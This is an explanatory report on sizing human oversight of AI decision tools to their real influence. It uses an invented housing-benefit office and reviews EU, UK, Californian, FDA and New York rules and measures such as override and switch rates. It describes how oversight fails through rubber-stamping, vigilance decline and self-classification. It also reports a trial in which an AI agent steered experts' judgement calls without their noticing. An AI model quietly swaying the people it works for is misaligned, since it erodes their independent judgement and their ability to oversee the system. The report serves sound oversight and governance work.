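# Matching human oversight to an AI system's real influence on decisions

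## What does it mean to match oversight to influence?

Human oversight of an AI system is the work an organisation assigns to people to monitor the system and step in to reduce the harm it may do. An organisation usually decides how much oversight a system needs when it approves the system, based on the system's official role. But the system's actual effect on decisions can change while its official role stays the same. Matching oversight to influence means basing the amount of oversight on that actual effect and adjusting it when the effect changes.

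An invented housing-benefit office decides 10,000 applications a month. An AI tool reads each application and its supporting documents, then recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker, who is free to reject the recommendation, signs the decision. The office approved the tool as an adviser and names the caseworker as the decision-maker in its paperwork.

Suppose caseworkers sign 10,000 decisions a month and override the tool in 300 of them. Their override rate (the share of AI recommendations that people reject or change) is 3%. The same records could come from an office where the tool changes few decisions or one where it changes many, depending on how often the caseworkers would have disagreed with the tool if they had worked without it. If they would have disagreed in 400 cases, including the 300 they overrode, the tool changed 100 decisions, or 1% of the total. If they would have disagreed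 in 1,500 cases, again including those 300, it changed 1,200 decisions, or 12%.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial to test whether experts who hand work to an AI agent (a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code) still make the decisions that matter. That is the usual assumption, according to *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended a policy. At each of several judgement calls, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. On the four analytical decisions, they chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet more than half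 rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

None of those analysts made a mistake by following the agent, since both options were defensible. A benefit application often has a right answer under the rules, so the trial applies mostly to the discretionary part of a caseworker's job, such as deciding whether to believe an applicant's explanation for a missing payslip.

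Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found nearly the opposite in a setting much more like the housing office. In verbatim transcripts of their discussions, child-welfare caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores and paid attention only to extremely high or low ones. They were unlikely to change a decision to fit the score. When they departed from it, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on historical data and lacked information about the context. Transcripts are imperfect evidence of what the caseworkers would have decided without a score. Still, knowing that a caseworker uses an AI tool is not enough to determine how much the tool influences decisions. Whatever influence these scores had was probably concentrated at the extremes, where an average over all cases would hide it.

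### Influence and stakes

An AI system's influence is how much its output changes what people decide, compared with what they would have decided without it. A lot of influence can be good, as when a tool corrects 1,200 of an office's bad decisions a month.

Reliance is a looser notion: people acting on an AI output, whether or not they have checked it. A caseworker who verifies the rent figure and then follows the recommendation relies on the tool, and so does one who never opens the file. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that monitors data protection in EU institutions, illustrates it with a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. When the AI's suggestion was incorrect, the radiologists'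 accuracy fell significantly, and experience did not protect them. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS argues, the process has in effect become an automated one. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and it wants organisations to presume automation wherever staff lean heavily on a system's recommendations. (Whether the law agrees is a separate matter.)

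The stakes of a decision are how much harm it would do if it were wrong and how hard it would be to reverse. They depend on the decision rather than the tool, so two outputs of the same tool can have different stakes. In the invented office, a tenant who is wrongly refused may lose their home before an appeal succeeds. A wrongful approval costs public money, some of which the office may get back.

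Oversight has to depend on both the AI's influence on a decision and the decision's stakes, because an AI error hurts someone only if it changes a decision that matters. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for drug makers, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), builds on this logic by combining two ratings into what it calls model risk. "Model influence" is how much the AI's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence on the same question. "Decision consequence" is how serious the bad outcome of an incorrect decision would be. The FDA wants companies to rate the two independently.

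In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, an AI system has low influence on a high-stakes decision. A manufacturer sells an injectable drug, Drug B, in multidose vials, and the AI inspects images of every vial to check the fill level. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch before release, so the AI is not the only check. The FDA rates the AI's influence low and the overall risk medium. The contrasting case is Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. An AI model alone decides which trial participants stay in hospital for 24 hours after a dose and which go home, and the FDA rates both the influence and the overall risk high.

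These ratings describe the arrangement as designed, so they are forecasts of influence in the counterfactual sense and may be wrong. The AI's influence on Drug B is low in practice only if someone at the plant would actually hold a batch because the sample looked wrong, even though the AI had passed every vial.

Appointment booking is a good example of high influence with low stakes. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe a system that schedules a hospital's patients automatically. They think it is enough for staff to monitor the outputs and intervene when something looks odd, because errors cause delays, missed appointments and some irritation but are unlikely to damage anyone's health. That seems right, but their "medium" rating for the system's influence seems too low. They justify it by saying that the system makes no safety-critical decisions, which is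 a fact about stakes, not influence. If the system picks the slot and nobody else looks, it has nearly all the influence over the decision. Correcting the rating moves the system from "low-medium" to "medium" in their risk matrix. This matters little for appointments, but if the hospital later used the same system to decide who gets seen first, staff would need a record of its true influence to recognize the danger.

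Both ratings apply only to a particular approved use, meaning the task, users and decisions for which an organisation reviewed and authorised the system. The FDA uses a similar term, "context of use", for the specific role and scope of a model in answering a specific question. In the housing office, the approved use is by trained caseworkers making first decisions on housing benefit with the file in front of them.

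### What counts as oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when their professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, having a person nearby is not enough. Somebody has to designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A caseworker who signs off on recommendations but never stops a bad one is therefore not providing effective oversight, even if the job description says they oversee the system.

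The same framework divides oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight works on single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight works on patterns. A system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many scans and eventually retrains it.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

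The caseworkers in the invented office provide only the real-time layer of oversight, and some failures can't be seen in real time. If the tool refuses self-employed applicants slightly too often, a caseworker who sees a few of them a week has no way to notice, but an analyst who compares refusal rates across all 10,000 decisions might.

Two widely used labels describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux, who both also worked on the three-layer framework, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The housing office has a gate, because no decision goes out unsigned. If it instead released every recommendation after two days unless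 a caseworker objected, it would have a switch. A refusal would then go out if the caseworker did nothing, whereas now it is held until someone signs it.

In Baum and Laux's account, a required sign-off remains a gate "however routine" it becomes, so knowing that a human is "in the loop" tells us little about oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. Two people in identical positions can also differ in whether they form a view independently or through the system's own picture of the case. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that when regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, organisations have an incentive to say a system has a human in the loop and to say no more about it.

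Baum and Laux go further and hold that true oversight is always an on-the-loop role. They argue that a person whose action the process needs in order to run is one of its working parts, and loses some of the distance that checking requires. That is awkward for the housing office, where the caseworker both makes the decision and is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. Baum and Laux accept that sometimes no other overseer is available. They propose putting someone structurally independent at the systemic or compliance layer, and designing the system to reveal disagreements between the caseworker's judgement and an independent benchmark.

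### Too little review, and too much

An organisation that underestimates a system's influence reviews too little and fails to prevent harm. The best-known welfare case is Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, which used computerised data matching rather than modern AI. The system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Poland's employment service had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, little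 training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

In both schemes the organisation could point to a human reviewer. Requiring more signatures would not obviously have helped, and too much review can also be a mistake. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that in-the-loop review of every AI system may be time-consuming and burdensome, and that it can delay urgent decisions. In the invented office, reading each file for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours a month, the full working time of roughly eleven people. Staff could not then spend those hours on the refusals that could make someone lose their home.

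The larger problem with too much review may be its effect on the reviewers. Suppose the tool is right in 98 files out of 100 and a caseworker reads 25 a day. The caseworker will meet about one error every two days, and will learn to expect that reading a file changes nothing. The EDPS describes the resulting decline in vigilance as well documented where people supervise systems that rarely fail. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance over critical engagement. So an office that demands full review of every file can end up with hardly any review, even though every file is signed. When a bad decision then comes to light, the people who designed the process can easily make a scapegoat of the person who signed it.

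### Why a good match expires

An office that matches oversight to influence correctly on the day of approval has done so only for the model, users, volume of work and connected systems in place at the time.

The supplier can update the model, or the model can stay the same while its inputs change. The FDA uses the term data drift for new inputs that differ from the data on which a model was trained, and warns that performance may shift as a result. A new kind of irregular gig income could cause this in the housing tool, and the error rate that justified a light check would then no longer hold.

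Users change too. They may rely on a tool more as they get used to it, and Gaube and colleagues see a dilemma in that using AI can wear down the expertise needed to oversee it, because people practise less and miss feedback. Staff turnover could reduce that expertise faster. A caseworker who joined after the tool arrived may never have decided an application unaided, and so has less independent judgement to set against the tool's recommendation.

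A rise in volume can weaken human review even if reviewers' attitudes don't change. If applications rise from 10,000 to 15,000 a month and the staff does not grow, the time available for each file falls from ten minutes to less than seven, while the procedure still requires a full reading.

A new connection to another system is perhaps the easiest change to miss, because another department can make it. Suppose the office's fraud team starts importing the tool's refusal recommendations to choose whom to investigate. This is downstream reuse, the use of a system's output in a later decision or another system, often outside the approved use. The tool's output now influences who comes under suspicion, including applicants whose recommended refusal a caseworker overturned. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend continuously monitoring a system and its context of use, and adjusting the level of oversight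 as the risks change. In the housing office, that would depend on the fraud team telling somebody that it was using the recommendations.

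## What counts as influencing a decision under current rules?

Several laws impose duties on the makers or users of an AI system only if the system has enough influence on decisions, but their tests for influence differ. Under the EU's AI Act, influence depends mainly on what the supplier intended the system to do. Under EU data protection law, it can depend on how heavily people rely on the output in practice. Under British and Californian rules, it depends on what the human reviewer does, and under the FDA's draft framework, on how much other evidence there is. The same tool in the same office can therefore count as influential under one rule but not under another.

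### The AI Act and the supplier's intended purpose

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has an annex that lists "high-risk" uses of AI in eight areas, such as employment and policing. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses (a "provider") must meet extra requirements, including making sure people can oversee the system. One listed use is evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives housing benefits as an example.

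Article 6(3) lets some systems with a listed use out of the high-risk class. It covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The Commission, following the Act's preamble, takes this to mean having no impact on the substance of a decision, and so none on its outcome. That sounds like a question about influence in the counterfactual sense, which an office could answer by comparing decisions made with and without the tool. But providers don't have to measure anything. They check whether the system's intended task fits one of four exemptions, which the Commission wants them to read narrowly:

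- **A narrow procedural task.** The system converts scanned documents into text, files them in fixed folders or spots duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores or ranks them.
- **Improving finished human work.** The system tidies the language of a promotion report after the manager has settled the rating. It may not offer a substantially different answer.
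- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The system compares completed eligibility checks with earlier ones and points out discrepancies. It may not propose outcomes in live cases, and a person must properly review a discrepancy before changing a decision.
- **A preparatory task.** The system gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. It may not evaluate the case.

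A recommendation about a specific case does not qualify for the preparatory exemption because the Commission considers that it plays a "decisive role" in the assessment. In one of the draft's examples, which closely resembles the invented housing tool, a system analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and recommends an outcome to a case handler. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk.

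Ranking fails for a similar reason. If an office can't process every application promptly, a system that ranks them affects when people get their money, even if it never recommends a refusal. The Commission applies the same reasoning to a tool that flags possible fraud for a human to investigate. The flag determines who faces scrutiny and delay, even though the human decides whether there was fraud.

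Adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's classification, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a provider could avoid that classification by promising oversight. However, the Commission allows the human's role to count as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

The draft exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits, because the system only summarises and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A handler with a long queue might well read only the summary. The summary would then determine which facts the handler knew about, but the provider could still claim the exemption based on how it meant people to use the system.

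Providers can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts either. If the joint outputs of several AI systems materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as a single system, and the parts lose any exemption they would have had alone. Suppose the housing office's supplier sold one module to extract income figures from payslips and another to compare those figures with the benefit rules. The extraction module would share the classification of the whole system, even though it looks procedural. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that act together for a high-risk purpose. A procedural module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't materially influence the examination of an individual case.

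A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Simply sorting people by age need not count, since it may involve no prediction or judgement. The rule can also affect tools that check human decision-makers. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for deviations from a company's past recruitment decisions might have been exempt, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. A housing office that used AI to look for inconsistent decisions would need to keep it from evaluating individual caseworkers' personal characteristics to qualify for an exemption.

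The draft guidelines, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, could still change. *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

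The high-risk rules were also due to start applying to the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Public bodies may have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use, according to the European Commission draft.

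### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. On a literal reading, an organisation could avoid this restriction by having a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice limited that option in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21).

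SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, and the agency described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA does know, but the rules on automated decisions wouldn't have required it to explain.

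The Court of Justice's test is the closest that EU law comes to the EDPS's view that heavy reliance turns a human decision into an automated one. Unlike the AI Act's classification, the test depends on what the recipient actually does with the output. The judgment sets no threshold for when a recipient draws "strongly" on the output, but the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

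But that shows agreement between score and decision, which, like a low override rate, can't establish influence by itself. Agreement may still be good enough as a legal test, since an applicant could hardly prove what a bank would have done without SCHUFA's score. Using it as the test makes it important to count refusals separately. Suppose the housing tool recommends 2,000 refusals and 8,000 approvals a month, and caseworkers override 300 recommendations in all, or 3%. If all 300 were refusals, caseworkers followed 85% of the recommended refusals. If all were approvals, they followed every recommended refusal, and the comparison with SCHUFA would be much stronger.

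### What the human reviewer does

UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". That wording comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the data protection regulator proposed an interpretation of it in March 2026, in the draft guidance page ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM stands for automated decision-making, and the ICO was the Information Commissioner's Office.) According to the ICO, the human should:

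- review the decision at a point when the review can really affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Neither someone who designed the system nor someone who only typed in the data counts as the human involved. The ICO also wants organisations to record what the human did and to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, since reviewers may find a complex profile hard to challenge.

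These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks. If caseworkers in the invented office read 2,000 of 10,000 files and signed the rest unread, those 8,000 decisions would have no meaningful human involvement. Reading a sample may still be an excellent way to estimate how often the tool is wrong, but it doesn't change the legal status of the decisions outside the sample.

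An organisation that fails the test hasn't necessarily broken the law. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the 2025 reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. If a decision uses sensitive categories of data, such as health, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a ground of substantial public interest. A housing office that takes an applicant's disability into account could easily fall under these stricter rules without planning to.

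The ICO's criteria are also still a draft. The ICO (2026) set its consultation to close on 29 May. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In mid-November, the regulator's online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

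The UK regulator, the ICO, seems to place the automated decision at a later step than the Court of Justice did. Its explainer *What is ADM?* treats an insurance risk score as profiling, and treats basing a premium on that score without meaningful human involvement as the automated decision. The example doesn't show how the ICO would treat a case like SCHUFA, where one company produced the score and another relied on it.

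California's test also depends on the reviewer. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about areas such as housing, jobs, lending and healthcare. Substantial replacement means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties, which include notifying people and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out.

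An earlier draft of the Californian rules would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency dropped that wording in 2025. As a result, a score can be the most important factor in a landlord's decision and still fall outside the rules, as long as the landlord analyses it together with the rest of the application and is free to disagree with it.

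### How much other evidence there is

The FDA's draft framework for drug makers, published for comment in January 2025, rates a model's influence by what other evidence the decision-maker has. The influence and consequence ratings together determine the model risk, which sets how much proof the FDA expects that the model is credible for its particular use. FDA guidance of this kind is a set of recommendations and does not bind companies, even in final form.

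If the evidence for a model turns out to be too weak, one remedy in the FDA's draft is to lower the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence. This is compatible with the European Commission's position that a provider can't lower a system's classification by adding a reviewer, because a reviewer doesn't necessarily add evidence. In the FDA's example, the maker of Drug B, an injectable, also measures a sample of vials, so it can discover an error that the AI missed. A caseworker who phones an employer to check a payslip also gains new evidence, but one who only reads the tool's explanation of its recommendation has the same evidence as before.

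### The housing tool under each test

How these rules apply to the housing tool depends partly on what its caseworkers do. The table compares an office where trained caseworkers read every file with one where they sign the recommendations without reading them. California's rules cover businesses rather than public bodies, and the FDA's framework covers drugs, so those two rows show what would follow if the same logic applied to the housing tool.

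| Test | Caseworkers read every file | Caseworkers sign unread |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably not an automated decision | Probably an automated decision |
| UK draft criteria | Meaningful human involvement | Solely automated |
| California (by analogy) | Outside the rules | Within the rules |
| FDA (by analogy) | Lower influence, with high consequence for refusals | High influence, with high consequence for refusals |

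The tool has the same classification under the AI Act in both offices because the supplier built it to evaluate eligibility, and caseworkers can't change that. This protects applicants when review gets worse, since the supplier's duties stay in place. But caseworkers could go from reading carefully to signing automatically without changing the tool's legal category, so no one could detect the decline from the classification.

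The tests based on the reviewer do respond to that change, and the result matters to applicants. In the UK, someone whose refusal was solely automated has a right under data protection law to contest it and have a human intervene. If the office wrongly believes that its caseworkers' signatures amount to meaningful involvement, it won't offer those safeguards, and applicants lose them because of a review that never happened. (They may still have an ordinary benefits appeal.)

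Most offices are probably somewhere between these two. Suppose caseworkers open every file, glance at the rent figure for two minutes and agree with the tool. The record would show that a trained person with authority looked at the case before the decision went out. It is hard to tell from a log whether that person "took into account" the relevant data or "analysed" it. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

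Even careful review doesn't guarantee low influence. The analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial would arguably have met all three of California's conditions for human involvement, yet they usually chose the option the agent favoured. The Californian and British tests establish whether a person was in a position to decide independently, but not what that person would have decided without the AI. An office where the tool changed 100 decisions and one where it changed 1,200 could therefore both pass.

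The FDA's approach is the only one of the five that grades influence and combines that grade with the stakes. For the housing tool, that would mean treating recommended refusals more strictly than recommended approvals. The AI Act puts both in the same class. The drawback of the FDA's approach is that the company making the ratings would often prefer them to be low.

### Who classifies the system, and when

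The AI Act has the same problem. The provider decides whether an exemption applies before the system goes on the market, and then benefits from having called the system preparatory. At that point no one has used the system on real cases, so its influence isn't yet visible. If caseworkers later read only the "preparatory" summary and not the full file, the provider's assessment is out of date, and the provider may never find out.

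The case for classifying in advance is that companies need to know their duties before they build a product. The Act requires a high-risk system to comply from the moment it goes on sale. If one customer's staff later stop reading files, the supplier can't add proper documentation or logging retroactively. It also can't easily know how each of its customers behaves. A classification based on measured influence could make the same product high-risk in one town and exempt in the next. It would also impose the duties only after the tool had become influential, too late to help the first applicants it harmed.

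That argument seems convincing for duties about how a supplier designs a system, but it is much weaker for duties about how an office uses one, because the office can observe its own caseworkers and change their instructions at any time. It also doesn't explain why the supplier should be the one to classify the system.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring algorithms to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Coverage therefore depends on how an employer actually uses the tool, and each employer judges this for itself.

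For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tool didn't carry enough weight to count. Outsiders can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

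Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *Auditing Work*, which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the auditing field. Because the law left key terms unclear, auditors, vendors and employers had largely worked out for themselves what it covered. Official enforcement didn't make up for this. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit of the department published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

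The New York evidence covers hiring in one city, so it can't show how European suppliers will behave. But it suggests that switching from intended purpose to actual use wouldn't solve the problem of self-classification, because New York's test already depends on actual use and companies could still decide privately that it didn't apply to them. Some may do so in good faith. In the UK, the ICO concluded from its work with recruiters that many were likely making solely automated decisions, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says the main lesson is that employers don't realise they are doing this.

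The AI Act partly addresses null compliance by making claims of exemption visible. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept both duties. National authorities can ask for the written assessment, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. A housing office considering an "exempt" tool can check in the database whether the tool's stated purpose matches the office's intended use. But the register covers only providers who accept that their system has a listed use and then claim an exemption. A provider that decides its product has no listed use has nothing to register, so the authorities would have to find the product some other way.

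## How can an AI system's real influence be measured?

Organisations can be wrong about how much their AI tools influence decisions. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, talked to more than 30 employers about automation in hiring. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (2026) that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. Most had believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose who went through.

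In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO gives the example of a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. But the manager concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button to reject them, the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

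The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them. It also did not measure the scores' counterfactual influence, which would require an employer to know what its managers would have decided without them. The ICO found that managers weren't really considering some candidates, but a manager who had read the red candidates' answers might have rejected nearly all of them anyway.

Asking people is the easiest way to measure an AI system's influence, but their answers are unreliable. The ICO's draft impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. Many of the employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said they checked. The analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial rarely mentioned the AI agent that had swayed their choices. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance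 to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and the same approach makes sense for influence.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate measures behaviour, and many offices can calculate it from their records. But a low rate has several possible explanations. Caseworkers and the tool may independently reach the same right answers. They may also make the same mistakes, such as misreading self-employed income. Or caseworkers may disagree with the tool at first and then defer to it.

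Consider two invented housing-benefit offices. In each, caseworkers' final decisions match the tool's recommendation in 980 of 1,000 cases.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool before seeing its recommendation | 860 | 970 |
| Disagreed at first | 140 | 30 |
| Switched to the tool's answer | 120 | 10 |
| Final agreement | 980 | 980 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Switch rate | 86% | 33% |
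| Decisions changed by the tool | 12% | 1% |

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the caseworker moved to the tool's answer. It is related to the other figures as follows:

- Decisions changed = initial disagreement rate × switch rate
- Override rate = initial disagreement rate × (1 − switch rate)

In Office A, the tool changes 12% of decisions (14% × 86%) and caseworkers override it in 2% (14% × 14%). In Office B, it changes 1% (3% × 33%) and caseworkers again override it in 2% (3% × 67%). Adding the two formulas shows that the share of decisions changed equals the initial disagreement rate minus the override rate. An office that knows its override rate therefore still needs to estimate how often its caseworkers would have disagreed with the tool on their own.

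These formulas assume that nobody moves away from the tool's answer. But a caseworker who was about to refuse an application might see the tool recommend refusal because of an out-of-date payslip, realise that the payslip is the problem, and approve. The tool has then changed the decision because its reason was unconvincing. If this happens often, subtracting the override rate from the initial disagreement rate underestimates the tool's influence.

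A high switch rate isn't necessarily bad. Office A's caseworkers may have switched 120 times because the tool had correctly identified 120 of their mistakes. To find out whether they switch for good reasons, the office needs cases with known answers. One example is a planted-error test, in which the office inserts outputs it knows are wrong to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Override rates in practice

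Override rates vary widely between systems. The algorithm that Poland's employment service used to categorise job seekers is at the low end. Early statistics suggested that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from when the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019. Clerks rarely overrode it mainly because they lacked time, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors.

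Those reasons suggest deference, but the override rate alone is compatible with almost any level of influence. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively made the decisions, while in others job centres used its category as only part of a broader assessment. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so staff could have a low opinion of the tool and still almost never override it.

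Clerks could also influence the result before the algorithm produced it. They interviewed the job seeker and had to match some open answers to fixed options, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different category could in principle have chosen a different option to get it, and that would not have appeared in the statistics as an override.

Alerts that interrupt doctors, for instance to warn of a possible problem with a prescription, are at the other extreme. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites a pooled estimate that clinicians override close to 90% of alerts from clinical decision-support systems, with individual studies ranging from 49% to 96%. The override rate is a much better measure of influence here. When an alert warns against a drug the doctor has already chosen, the initial disagreement rate is close to 100%, so an override rate of 90% implies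 a switch rate of about 10%.

If the tool never leads people to reject an answer they would have chosen without it, the share of decisions it changes is at most 100% minus the override rate. A 90% override rate therefore limits its influence to 10% of decisions, but a 1% override rate only limits it to 99%. Organisations that cite a low override rate as evidence that their tool works well with human judgement are relying on a figure that barely limits how much influence the tool could have.

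Override logs take almost no extra work to compile if the system already stores both the recommendation and the final decision. They are most useful when an office counts recommended refusals and approvals separately. The number of overrides logged depends on what counts as an override and how much trouble overriding causes the caseworker. If caseworkers must write a justification to reject a recommendation but not to accept it, some disagreements will not be logged.

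### Time per case

Review times can show that a caseworker can't have read a file. An office can calculate the share of decisions signed faster than the minimum time needed to read the documents:

- Fast-signature rate = decisions signed in less than the minimum reading time ÷ all decisions

Suppose reading a file in the invented housing office takes at least three minutes, and caseworkers sign 6,000 of 10,000 decisions less than three minutes after opening the file. Then they read at most 4,000 files properly, and possibly far fewer, because a file can be open while the caseworker does something else.

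This measure is easy to collect, but it shows the amount of review, not the tool's influence. A caseworker might rightly sign a simple application in one minute because they reached the same answer as the tool at a glance. People also work at different speeds. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among 19 veterinary radiologists, the fastest averaged just over a minute per X-ray and the slowest more than six. It is therefore better to compare caseworkers' times with their own earlier times on similar files than with their colleagues' times. A caseworker who spends six minutes on recommended approvals and one minute on recommended refusals is behaving like the hiring manager with the red candidates.

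### Recording a judgement first

The most direct way to find the initial disagreement rate is to ask caseworkers for their own decision before showing them the tool's. The office can then count how often they switch and calculate the figures for Office A or Office B without guessing. However, committing to an answer makes people less willing to change it.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI diagnostic tool. Some saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The others had to record provisional diagnoses first and could then revise them.

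The radiologists who recorded their diagnoses first hardly ever changed them. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to 5% of the cases in which they had initially disagreed with the AI. In 65 of those revisions, they switched to the AI's answer. In the other five they apparently moved away from it, so the assumption that nobody moves away from the AI's answer was nearly true here.

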